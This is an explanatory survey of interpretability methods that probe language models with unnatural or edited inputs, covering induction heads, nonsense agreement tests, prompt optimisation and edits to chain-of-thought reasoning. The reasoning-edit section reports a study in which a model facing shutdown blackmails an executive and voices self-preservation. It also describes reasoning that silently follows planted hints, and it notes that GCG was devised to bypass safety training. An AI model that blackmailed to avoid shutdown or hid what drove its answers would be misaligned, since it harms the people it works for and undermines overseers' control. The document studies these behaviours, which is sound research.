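A model can often reach the right answer to an ordinary sentence in more than one way. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it can predict "sat" because that word followed "cat" earlier in the text, or because "sat" often followed "cat" in its training text. Most natural edits change both cues or neither, so a researcher can expect to learn almost nothing about which cue the model uses, however many sentences they try. To separate the cues, the researcher needs a text that contains one without the other, and such a text may make no sense.

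### Random tokens as a test of copying

Some attention heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and make that token more likely to come next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, call these induction heads and define them by their behavior on random text. They drew 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common, repeated the sequence four times and put a start-of-text token in front. An induction head must both attend to the tokens that followed the current token in earlier repeats and raise the logits of the tokens it attends to. The prefix-matching score measures the first behavior as the average share of the head's attention that goes to those tokens, and a separate score measures the second.

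A model can't use familiar phrases to predict random tokens. Olsson and colleagues point out that the test also rules out a head that attends to any earlier word that would fit well next, even if that word never followed the current one. On ordinary text, such a head could easily be mistaken for an induction head. The test is still standard. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) applies it with 128 random tokens shown twice, and counts a head as an induction head if its score exceeds 0.3, where chance is about 0.008.

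Random text can also give a false negative. Olsson and colleagues mistakenly left the start-of-text token out of the sequences for their second score, and report that some heads that matched prefixes on real text would get abnormally low scores without it. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026) reports that about 60% of all attention in Mistral-7B goes to "sink" tokens such as the start-of-text token, where a head puts its attention when it has nothing to contribute. A head without its usual sink may therefore score low for reasons unrelated to copying.

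### Whether the copying heads matter on ordinary text

Olsson and colleagues also looked for copying in ordinary text. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models became better at completing "Dursleys" when induction heads formed during training. They also became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. That error is good evidence of copying, because general knowledge of English would not lead a model to make it.

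"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" removed heads from small models and measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a document than the 50th. In models made only of attention layers, almost all of this improvement came from induction heads. The evidence was weaker for small models with MLP layers, and for the largest models, with up to 13 billion parameters, it consisted only of correlations and a few examples.

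There is less support for the broader claim that induction heads explain most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) gave 12 models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, ten worked examples of a task and then a new question. Removing the heads with the highest random-token scores lowered accuracy, but some of these heads also carried a compact summary of the task, known as a function vector. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the main function vector heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads.

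This may explain why *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports losses of up to 20% from removing induction heads. It doesn't overturn the original measurements, because Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads affected the gap between the 50th and 500th tokens more than function vector heads did in models above 345 million parameters. The random-token test correctly identified heads that copy, but it could not show how much other tasks depend on them.

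Tests on repeated text also cannot show how often induction heads copy in normal use. Oskin ran Mistral-7B on passages from four novels and sorted its attention by target, excluding attention sinks. Only 1.7% of the remaining attention went to the token after the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, and another 1.7% went to similar targets matched on the model's internal state. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures how far each head departs from its predicted average behaviour. Induction heads ranked in the bottom third on this measure for natural text, but four of them showed the largest increases of any heads on repeated text.

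A small share of attention can still matter. Oskin found sixteen heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current word. Copying what followed the positions they attended to helped predict the model's next token more than any rule that ignored attention. A survey of natural text would tend to underrate such heads because they are useful only at certain points.

### Two ways to copy the same word

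When a model has two mechanisms for one task, they can also be hard to tell apart in ordinary text. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that models copy text both token by token, using "token heads", and as whole units of meaning, using "concept heads". To find these attention heads, they used sequences of random tokens, some of which ended in a real name several tokens long. They patched one head at a time into a corrupted prompt that lacked the first copy of the sequence. Token heads raised the probability of the next random token. Concept heads raised the probability of the name's second token before the model had read the first, which suggests that they carry the whole name.

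They then gave Llama-2-7b lists of ten words to copy or convert, and replaced the activations of one set of heads with their averages.

| Task | Without the main token heads | Without the main concept heads |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | Fails | Little effect |
| Copy English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Give translations, synonyms or antonyms | Little effect | Accuracy falls |

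A researcher who tested only English copying would conclude that neither the token heads nor the concept heads matter, because either set can do the copying when the other is removed. Nonsense exposes the token heads because it has no meaning for the concept heads to carry. But tests on nonsense alone would miss the concept heads, which natural tasks such as translation reveal. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b gave similar results, but the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

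Feucht and colleagues also prompted Llama-2-7b to copy a literary sentence with 32 token heads disabled. The model paraphrased it instead, keeping most of the meaning but dropping and reordering words. This result supports the two-route account on ordinary text, where a score for single-word copying had shown nothing.

To get random tokens, Feucht and colleagues shuffled the tokens of real documents instead of drawing from the whole vocabulary, because a vocabulary contains tokens that the model rarely saw in training. Such tokens could make copying fail for reasons unrelated to the copying mechanism.

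### Nonsense sentences as a test of grammar

A model can choose "bark" over "barks" in "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark" either because the subject is plural or because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically* (Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018) separated these explanations by using sentences that are grammatical but absurd, like Noam Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" (1957), to which the title alludes.

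"Colorless Green Recurrent Networks Dream Hierarchically" takes real sentences in which at least three words separate two words that must agree in number. It makes nine nonsense versions of each by replacing every noun, verb, adjective and adverb with a random word of the same type and grammatical form, leaving words such as "the" and "for" alone. For example, "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" becomes "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The model passes if it gives "finds" a higher probability than "find".

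The models were LSTMs, a design that reads text one word at a time and was common before today's language models. The table gives their accuracy in per cent. The last two columns show the accuracy of two restricted models on the same nonsense text. One used counts of phrases up to five words long, and the other was an LSTM that saw only five words at a time.

| Language | LSTM, ordinary sentences | LSTM, nonsense | Phrase counts, nonsense | Five-word LSTM, nonsense |
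|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1 | 85.5 | 52.8 | 78.0 |
| English | 81.0 | 74.1 | 43.4 | 58.2 |
| Hebrew | 94.7 | 80.8 | 61.7 | 77.5 |
| Russian | 96.1 | 88.8 | 56.8 | 85.7 |

Neither memorised phrases nor meaning can explain the results on nonsense sentences. Relying on phrase counts did about as badly as always choosing the more common form. In Russian, the LSTM limited to a five-word window came close to the full LSTM, but this doesn't count against the grammatical explanation, because the two words that must agree were often close enough to fit in that window.

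LSTM accuracy was 7 to 14 points lower on nonsense sentences than on ordinary ones. The drop could come from the loss of meaning or from the text being unlike anything in training. A comparison with people suggests a third explanation, that some nonsense sentences are more ambiguous. Native Italian speakers' accuracy fell from 94.5% to 88.4% on the same sentences, almost the same drop as the LSTM's. In the Italian for "orchard of rules truly pedestrian", "pedestrian" should agree with "orchard", but both people and the model tended to attach it to "rules".

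Random replacement can also remove ambiguity. For English sentences with two joined verbs, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 82.5%. Some of the originals were hard because the second verb could be read as a noun, as in "if you have any questions or need". For sentences where a clause separates the subject from its verb, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.7%. The modest average change for English therefore combines two large changes in opposite directions, and it comes from only 41 original sentences.

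*On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2021) takes the result to show that the networks extract quite abstract rules of syntax. The nonsense test alone doesn't establish that, because it removes meaning but keeps word order and word endings. In "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds", a network could succeed by copying the number of the previous verb. Gulordava and colleagues examined Italian sentences where this shortcut would fail, because a word of the same type but the opposite number came between the two words that had to agree. Both the LSTM and people became less accurate as these distracting words increased, and accuracy fell more sharply in nonsense.

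The LSTM's high accuracy on ordinary sentences does not show that it handles agreement there the same way it does in nonsense. It could use grammar when it has nothing else and rely on meaning when meaning is available. The nonsense results also compare two words to which the model gave low probability. It never ranked either one first, and the words it ranked highest were common ones that made more sense. To find out what the model uses on ordinary text, a researcher would have to identify the components that handle agreement in nonsense and disable them on real sentences, as Olsson and colleagues did with induction heads.

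### Searching for the text that activates a feature most

In these tests, researchers knew which explanations they wanted to separate. When they have no hypothesis about what a component does, they can let an algorithm write the text. Feature visualisation searches for the input that most strongly activates a chosen feature, which may be a single neuron or a direction in activation space. If $f(t)$ is the feature's activation on prompt $t$, maximising $f$ alone usually produces gibberish. Researchers who want readable text therefore subtract a penalty:

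$$L_\lambda(t) = f(t) - \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}(t), \qquad \mathrm{CE}(t) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})$$

The cross-entropy, CE, is the average surprisal of the prompt's $n$ tokens under a language model. The weight $\lambda$ is the amount of activation the search will trade for a one-unit reduction in CE. At $\lambda = 0$, fluency has no effect on the search.

No single value suits every feature, so Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, search with several values at once. The prompts they keep form a frontier, on which the only way to get a higher activation is to accept less fluent text. Their published results for one neuron in layer 27 of Pythia-12B show what $\lambda$ does. Scoring those prompts with the formula gives a different winner at each of these values:

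| $\lambda$ | Highest-scoring prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | "selection poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m" | 4.59 | 7.35 |
| 0.5 | "wont get taken. I think Jace is the surprise m" | 3.30 | 4.61 |
| 1 | "wont win it. I think Jace is the best m" | 2.66 | 3.64 |
| 10 | "wont get it. I think Jace is the best m" | 2.27 | 3.37 |

Two neighbouring prompts on the frontier can also serve as a controlled edit. Replacing the final "m" in the last prompt with a full stop makes the text slightly more fluent but lowers the neuron's activation from 2.27 to −0.11. The activation therefore depends heavily on that last token, which would be hard to guess from the gibberish prompt alone.

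The algorithm, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), works as follows:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens, and choose eight values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 10.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient of the objective to estimate how much each possible token would improve the score at each position. Keep the 512 most promising tokens per position.
3. Make 32 variants of each prompt by replacing one token, at a random position, with one from that list.
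4. Run the model on all 256 variants. For each $\lambda$, keep the variant with the highest score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 300 rounds. Every 30 rounds, pick a new $\lambda$ at random, keep only the best prompt for that value and discard the rest, so that the search can escape a dead end.

With one prompt and $\lambda = 0$, this becomes Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which other researchers devised to find text that makes models ignore their safety training.

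### Optimised prompts and dataset examples

The usual alternative is to run a model over a large body of text and collect the passages that activate a feature most. Thompson and colleagues compared the two approaches on a neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B. They took the 64 strongest examples from 500 million tokens of the model's training text and ran EPO 60 times. At a cross-entropy of 4, close to the average of 3.7 for passages of this length, EPO's prompts activated the neuron 1 to 1.5 units more than the dataset examples did. The strongest prompt reached an activation of 10.16, but it was much less natural, with a cross-entropy of 8.16.

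The neuron responded to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo", but also to misspellings such as "exmaple" and to combinations such as "ie example, if". It responded more strongly to the combinations, which suggests that it adds up evidence from several phrases rather than just responding to any one of them. This is hard to tell from ordinary text because people rarely write "i.e." and "for example" together.

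One run could easily have missed this, because the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 depending on the random starting prompt. More seriously, many prompts unrelated to examples produced activations of up to 5, so "responds to examples" describes only the neuron's strongest responses. Thompson and colleagues warn that the top prompts can mislead when they don't represent how a feature typically behaves.

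EPO also lost its advantage when they required natural text. They chose random directions in activation space and searched for prompts whose activations aligned with those directions. EPO found the strongest alignments when its prompts could be any text. When they kept only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, roughly two standard deviations above average, a scan of 100 million tokens of real text found slightly stronger alignments. That limit still admits strange text, such as "HELSTON but has not escaped entirely un", which has a cross-entropy of 4.4.

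### Whether the prompts need to be fluent

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) question whether fluency helps at all. They studied features of Gemma 2 2B from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of features, using only a few at a time. On 486 features, plain GCG found a stronger prompt than EPO 63.2% of the time. However, the two methods differed in more than fluency. Their version of GCG developed six prompts independently, while EPO's prompts compete and tend to become variations of one another. They also ran EPO for 50 rounds instead of 300.

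They tested fluency more directly by adding the fluency penalty to GCG on 50 hard features, with $\lambda$ set to 0.3, 1, 3 and 9. Larger values lowered the final activation. If the penalty kept the search out of dead ends, some value should have raised it.

A prompt that activates a feature less strongly might still be useful if it is easier to understand. To test this, three raters, one of them an author of the paper, judged prompts for 60 features. These were the 50 hard features and ten more chosen because optimisation had produced a higher activation than the strongest dataset example. For each feature, the raters saw three prompts in random order, one each from plain GCG, GCG with $\lambda = 1$ and ADAPT, the paper's own method. They rated each prompt from 1, for no visible pattern, to 5, for an obvious pattern that matched the dataset examples.

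Without any fluency penalty, activation correlated with rating at 0.645. The vast majority of prompts with higher activation than the strongest dataset example were readable, though often ungrammatical. The ratings hardly changed with $\lambda = 1$. Cardoso and colleagues conclude that optimising for activation recovers meaningful patterns rather than merely exploiting quirks of the model.

The correlation is substantial but leaves more than half of the variation in ratings unexplained. Including ten features chosen for their high activations probably increased the correlation, since a wider range in one variable tends to strengthen it. The comparison also used only one penalty strength, which may have been too weak to matter. Activations are larger in later layers, where most of these features came from, so a penalty of one unit per unit of surprise can be small compared with them.

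ADAPT's prompts had the highest ratings, and its search uses fluency in three ways. It builds its first prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, draws about half of its later changes from the model's predictions, and applies a fluency penalty that grows during the search. But ADAPT also differs from GCG in other ways, so its success doesn't show that fluency helped. Still, the experiment gives no reason to give up natural text as a starting point. In a separate test, GCG did better from a fluent starting prompt than from a random one in 62% of cases.

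The larger issue is that the raters had already read the researchers' explanation of the feature, and seen the dataset examples that activated it most, when they rated a prompt. A rater who has just read that a feature responds to Marvel films can easily see that a prompt containing "Avengers" fits. The ratings therefore measure how well a prompt matches a known pattern, not whether someone could discover the pattern from the prompt. All of these features had dataset examples, but optimisation would be most useful for features without them.

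Even a perfect match would be weak evidence of how a feature behaves on normal text. The raters compared optimised prompts with dataset examples, but both activate the feature extremely strongly, so neither shows its typical activity. The "example" neuron would score well on this test even though it also responds moderately to many unrelated prompts. A better test would show people only the optimised prompts, ask them to describe what the feature detects, and use their descriptions to predict its activation on ordinary sentences, including those where it is weak or absent.

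Cardoso and colleagues argue that fluency matters less for feature visualisation than for attacks on a model. An attack can produce the same output through many internal mechanisms, while a prompt optimised for feature visualisation has to activate one specified feature. But strange text can still activate that feature through internal pathways that ordinary text does not use.

### How internal features change as text becomes less familiar

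To see how unfamiliar text affects a model's features, researchers need to know what text the model was trained on. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) controlled this by training a small GPT-2-style model on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories by GPT-4 that should contain no spelling mistakes. The model read one character at a time, so a typo could not change how the text split into tokens. They then misspelled a growing share of the words, with one typo per word and no change in word length, and counted the active features in each story with a sparse autoencoder.

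The number of active features rose almost linearly as more words had typos. With a typo in every word, the sixth of the model's eight layers had nearly 30% more active features than on clean text. Suresh and colleagues call the extra features spurious and conclude that unfamiliar text makes the model infer concepts that aren't there.

The experiment can't fully support that conclusion, because the autoencoder was also trained only on clean stories. The model may represent a misspelled word in a simple way that the autoencoder never learned to describe, so the autoencoder has to approximate it with many unrelated features. A second autoencoder, trained on the same model's activations for both clean and misspelled text, could help settle this. If typos still activated many more features, the increase would probably come from the model.

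They also combined two signs of unfamiliarity into an "energy score" for an activation $x$:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

The first term is the error of the autoencoder's reconstruction $\hat{x}$, divided by its typical error $s$ on training text. In the second term, $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $p_i$ is how often that feature was active in training, so rare features add more. With typos in half of the words, the average score rose about 8%, from 527.9 to 568.7. With typos in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped heavily with those for clean text, so a mild shift is hard to detect in a single passage. On those texts the energy score was also almost uncorrelated with Mahalanobis distance, so two researchers using different measures could disagree about which edits stay close to natural text.

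In Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model trained on varied text, typos also activated more features. Misspelling 5% of the words in questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, lowered the model's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%. The typos could have caused both changes independently, so this doesn't show that the extra features led to the wrong answers. Testing that would require suppressing the extra features while the model reads the misspelled questions and checking whether its accuracy recovers.

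## Editing a model's written reasoning: inserted sentences or resampled ones

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, sometimes hundreds of sentences long, before it answers. Since each token it writes becomes input for the next, replacing a sentence of this reasoning is an input edit. Unlike an edit to the user's prompt, it changes text that the model normally writes itself. An edit is therefore natural if the new text is on-policy, meaning text the model would itself write at that point. A sentence it would hardly ever write there is off-policy.

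### Planting mistakes

Researchers began editing models' reasoning to find out whether models use it, since a model could choose an answer first and then write reasoning that doesn't affect the answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They had a second model rewrite one sentence of the reasoning to contain a mistake, then had the first model continue from there and answer. In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly calculated that 7.2% of the population have at least four. After the edit changed 24% to 20%, it calculated 6% and chose a wrong option.

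Lanham and colleagues took a changed answer as a sign that the model was using its written reasoning, and an unchanged answer as a sign that it had settled on the answer before writing the reasoning. Answers changed about 52% of the time on algebra problems and 7% on easy science questions, averaged over the positions where the mistake was inserted. The researchers concluded that models rely heavily on their written reasoning for some tasks and hardly at all for others.

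But a model that uses its reasoning can also notice a mistake and correct it. von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, edited the reasoning of nine open models on 600 maths problems that all nine could solve. Most of the edits changed a single step, for example by adding a false fact or substituting a paragraph from Wikipedia. The models usually still reached the right answer. When a passage about slavery appeared in its reasoning on a problem about a two-digit number, one model wrote "Wait, hold on" and returned to the problem. The Wikipedia text made the reasoning about 2.6 times as long in the median model, not counting the inserted text. The models processed the edits, but checking only their final answers would not have shown this.

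Correction of the inserted mistakes probably doesn't explain the differences between tasks that Lanham and colleagues found. They also cut the reasoning short and asked for an immediate answer, which adds no foreign text, and the tasks ranked in almost the same order. The size of the effect is less certain. Regenerating the rest of the reasoning can change the answer by chance, so the effect of a mistake is the difference between regenerating with it and regenerating from the same point without it.

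### Letting the model write the replacement

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that off-policy edits understate how much reasoning matters. They cite the planted mistakes as an example of handwritten text, but a language model wrote them. The mistakes are still off-policy, because that model was prompted to write an error.

Their main test uses a scenario in which a model handles a company's email. It learns that an executive is about to have it wiped and that he is having an affair, and it sometimes blackmails him. Macar and colleagues wanted to know whether a sentence expressing doubt, say, or an ethical concern would deter it. Their on-policy edit works as follows:

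1. Cut the reasoning off at a chosen position.
2. Have the model write many possible next sentences from the text before the cut.
3. Convert each sentence into an embedding that represents its meaning, and keep those close to the intended meaning.
4. Let the model continue from a kept sentence, and compare how often it blackmails with how often it did before.

They compared resampling with inserting handwritten sentences, sentences from another model's reasoning, and sentences that the same model had written in a different context. All three kinds of off-policy sentence had effects clustered near zero. Resampled sentences had larger effects. For some targets, they eliminated blackmail or, in a second scenario, whistleblowing, but these were extreme cases. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions. Off-policy sentences still had weaker effects when an AI agent wrote them with access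 to the model's token probabilities.

Macar and colleagues also classified the 128 characters after each insertion by whether the model carried on as before, acknowledged the inserted sentence without changing course, or changed its plan. Each cell of the table gives the percentages for these three results, in that order.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
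| Handwritten | 24.5 / 10.7 / 64.7 | 14.0 / 7.5 / 78.5 | 9.2 / 26.2 / 64.7 |
| From another model | 26.1 / 9.7 / 64.2 | 25.7 / 3.8 / 70.5 | 24.2 / 25.9 / 49.9 |
| Same model, other context | 27.6 / 10.3 / 62.0 | 17.8 / 4.5 / 77.8 | 22.5 / 28.9 / 48.6 |
| Resampled | 11.4 / 21.1 / 67.4 | 7.1 / 5.5 / 87.4 | 32.3 / 12.6 / 55.1 |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as handwritten ones. But it mostly just acknowledged them instead, and the rate of plan changes rose by less than three percentage points, which can't easily explain the much larger difference in outcomes. The advantage of resampling doesn't extend to maths problems, where the model ignored resampled sentences more than three times as often as handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest this is because a mathematical correction depends less on its context.

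### Why resampled sentences might work better

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) say in slides for a conference talk that off-policy text triggers error correction, in which the model overwrites a sentence as "not me" or "not relevant". But the text is a language model's only record of who wrote a sentence. If the preceding text is the same, a given sentence leads to the same probabilities for what follows, whether the model generated it or a researcher typed it. Resampled sentences can therefore do better than inserted ones only because their wording or position differs.

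The handwritten and resampled sentences clearly differ in wording. One handwritten sentence, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", could refer to anything. A resampled one, "However, that's speculative", came straight after the idea that the executive's lover might have his passcode. The filter treats sentences like these as similar in meaning, but the second rejects a specific plan. This could also explain why the model's own sentences did so little in other contexts, where they had the right style but no longer referred to anything nearby.

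Resampled sentences could appear to have a larger effect than handwritten ones because they are tested at different positions, even if the wording were identical. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model blackmails in 50% of continuations from one position in its reasoning and in 100% from another. A sentence expressing doubt lowers these rates to 10% and 95%. If the model only ever writes such sentences at the first position, where the outcome is less settled, resampling tests only that position and finds a drop of 40 percentage points. A researcher who inserts the same sentence by hand at both positions finds an average drop of 22.5 points. To rule out this explanation, researchers would have to insert handwritten sentences only where resampling had found a match, and compare the two at each position.

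Work on inserted text suggests that whether a model returns to its usual preference depends more on whether the text argues against that preference than on whether it sounds foreign. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked models about harmless preferences, such as whether they prefer independent or big-budget games, and inserted reasoning or answers that the models had not written. When another model reworded the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models were much more likely to identify it as foreign when asked, but the rewording had little consistent effect on whether they returned to their usual preference. They returned to it far more often when the inserted text argued against it.

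Foreign text can also have large effects. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. They collected reasoning that followed the hint without mentioning it, then placed openings of that reasoning, of increasing length, under the same question without the hint. The longer the opening, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The blogger intentionallydense repeated this in *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, giving the 14B model's reasoning to two smaller models. With all of the reasoning included, the rate of hinted answers rose from 29% to 93% in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and from 31% to 77% in Qwen3-1.7B.

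These figures partly reflect the last sentences, which tend to give the answer away, but the rate was already rising before them. The replication also tried reasoning that led to the correct answer. On 13 of 35 questions, Qwen3 followed only one of the two pieces of reasoning, usually the one that agreed with the answer it already tended to give. intentionallydense also found that the 47 problems in the original data contained only 38 distinct questions. The replication does not cover the comparison between inserted and resampled sentences.

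Resampling also can't test an idea that the model never expresses, and it takes many samples to test a rare one. If a model writes an ethical objection at a given point once in a thousand tries, a researcher needs about a thousand samples to get one example. If the model never writes one, the researcher can only find out how it would respond by inserting a handwritten objection. The response may matter in practice, because models also read text from tools, other models and people.

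### Keeping an idea out of the reasoning

Removing a sentence may have little effect because the model writes the same idea again a few lines later. Macar and colleagues measure this tendency, which they call resilience. They resample the reasoning from the sentence onwards and find the new sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, they count the idea as having returned and resample again from the new sentence. The resilience score is the number of rounds that the idea survives.

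They then define two measures of importance. Let $S_i$ be the original sentence and $A$ the outcomes when it stays. Let $T_i$ be the sentence that takes its place after resampling, $T_j$ any sentence from there on, and $A'$ the outcomes of the resampled runs. The sign $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from". The first measure requires only that the immediate replacement differ:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

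The second, "counterfactual++ importance", requires the idea to stay absent from the rest of the reasoning:

$$\text{importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i)\ \|\ p(A)\,\big]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of outcomes have the same distribution and grows as they diverge.

In the blackmail scenario, the first measure gave similar scores to every kind of sentence. On the second measure, sentences that form a plan stood out, while statements of self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. If two outcomes were equally likely, a score in that range would mean their probabilities shifted by roughly two to four percentage points. Self-preservation statements were also the easiest to remove, lasting about one to four rounds. Macar and colleagues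 conclude that these statements mostly rationalise the blackmail rather than cause it.

The high score for plans may overstate their effect, because the second measure selects runs by what happens later in them. Suppose the removed sentence is a plan to threaten the executive by email. Runs in which no such plan reappears will rarely end in blackmail, even if removing the sentence did nothing and the model later chose its plan by chance. The measure would still show a large effect in that case.

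This selection is less of a problem for the finding about self-preservation. If runs without self-preservation statements also tended to be runs without blackmail, the selection would raise the statements' score, but that score stayed near zero. However, the prompt still mentions the shutdown the model faces, which could affect its actions even if it never states a wish to survive. Macar and colleagues accept that their method can't rule out a motive missing from the written reasoning.

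In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) don't filter by meaning. They measure a step's importance as the change in the probability of reaching the model's original answer, using 50 continuations from just before the step and 50 from just after it. In one geometry problem, a sentence questioning a point's coordinates raised this probability from about 52% to 94%. A similar, earlier sentence questioning the problem's setup had no effect.

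This method has a different weakness. If a model is almost certain to write a step, the probability measured before the step already reflects it, so even an indispensable step scores near zero. The scores also vary by chance. With 50 runs on each side and a probability near one half, the difference has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Du and colleagues warn that testing hundreds of steps separately produces many false positives, and they look for lasting changes along the whole chain instead.

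In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed by not generating new text. They delete one step at a time, leave the rest of the reasoning unchanged, and measure how much less probable the later steps become. This takes only about one pass through the model per step. It explains why one particular chain continued as it did, but not what the model would have concluded without the step. The shortened text is also off-policy whenever a later sentence refers to something deleted.

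### Holding the randomness fixed

Two continuations of the same text usually differ even without an edit, because the model chooses tokens partly at random. Resampling deals with this by averaging over many runs. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, instead reuse the same randomness. They write the choice of each token as

$$w_t = \arg\max_{w}\,\big[\,\ell(w \mid w_{<t}) + U_t(w)\,\big]$$

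where $\ell$ is the token's logit given the preceding text and $U_t(w)$ is a random number from the Gumbel distribution, drawn separately for every token and position. Picking the highest total reproduces the model's usual probabilities exactly. Given a text that the model has written, researchers can draw noise values that would have produced it, change something, and generate again with the same values.

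Suppose "send" has a logit of 2.0 and noise of 0.1, and "wait" has a logit of 1.5 and noise of 0.4. The totals are 2.1 and 1.9, so the model writes "send". With the same noise, the model still writes "send" if a change raises the logit of "wait" by 0.1, but writes "wait" if the increase is 0.3. The new text therefore differs from the original only where the change alters which word has the highest total. Ordinary resampling draws new noise, so it could have switched the word by chance.

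Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to study changes to GPT-2 XL and Llama 3 8B, such as steering their activations or editing their stored facts. Changes aimed at gender also altered unrelated continuations. They did not insert sentences into reasoning, but researchers could use the same method to see how one particular chain would have continued after an edit. It would not make an unnatural sentence more natural, because it controls only the text that follows. An inserted sentence also shifts the position of every later token, so researchers would have to decide which noise values to reuse at which positions.

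The method also assumes a particular way of using random numbers to generate text, which can't be confirmed from the model's outputs. Different ways can give the same probabilities for every text but different predictions of what the model would have written after a change. Ravfogel and colleagues choose the Gumbel version because it is simple and has long been used in research on human decisions.

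## Searching for prompt edits that explain a behaviour

Resampled reasoning and LIME-LLM's fluent rewrites both use a language model to word the edits. A language model can also decide what to edit. Given an odd response, an investigator model can list possible causes, edit the prompt to remove one, run the model under study again and use the result to choose its next edit. It needs only a few edits because it chooses each one to distinguish between particular hypotheses.

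*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) presents CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system that does this. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues judge explanations by counterfactual simulatability, an idea they credit to Yanda Chen and colleagues. By this standard, a good explanation of a behaviour should help an observer predict what the model will do when the input changes.

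### How CHIVE works

1. Sample. Run the model under study on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations between users and chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Screen. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and rates from 1 to 5 how unexpected the behaviour is. CHIVE continues if the rating is at least 3 and the behaviour occurs in at least 30% of responses. The investigator also writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether a single response shows the behaviour.
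3. Investigate. The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt and collects 30 new responses, and a separate model answers the yes-or-no question for every response. The effect of the edit is the change in the share of "yes" answers.
4. Verify. A judge model reads the record and scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the explanation. For the data they use to test other methods, Karvonen and colleagues average five such scores and keep investigations that reach at least 8.

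In one investigation, a user had asked Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, to explain a 50-line animation script containing this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` returns a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. `randomNum(10, 2)` multiplies that number by 10, rounds down to get a whole number from 0 to 9, and adds 2, so the result ranges from 2 to 11. 26 of Gemma's 30 responses wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed `max` and `min` to `a` and `b`, only 1 of 30 did.

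The result supports the hypothesis that the names mislead Gemma, since a function with a "max" of 10 sounds as if it can't return 11. It counts against the idea that the arithmetic is too hard, because the arithmetic didn't change. But Gemma might instead have recognised `max` and `min` from similar code and repeated a familiar description. The investigator's other edits help test this and several other hypotheses.

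| Edit | Responses with the error | What the edit tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | |
| Names become `a` and `b` | 3% | Whether the names matter |
| Only `max` becomes `a` | 17% | Whether `min` is enough by itself |
| Only `min` becomes `offset` | 7% | Whether `max` is enough by itself |
| Names become `upper` and `lower` | 57% | Whether other names that suggest a range also mislead |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% | Whether the surrounding code matters |
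| Added comment explaining both parameters | 73% | Whether an explanation overrides the names |
| Request to find bugs | 43% | Whether Gemma is avoiding criticism of the code |
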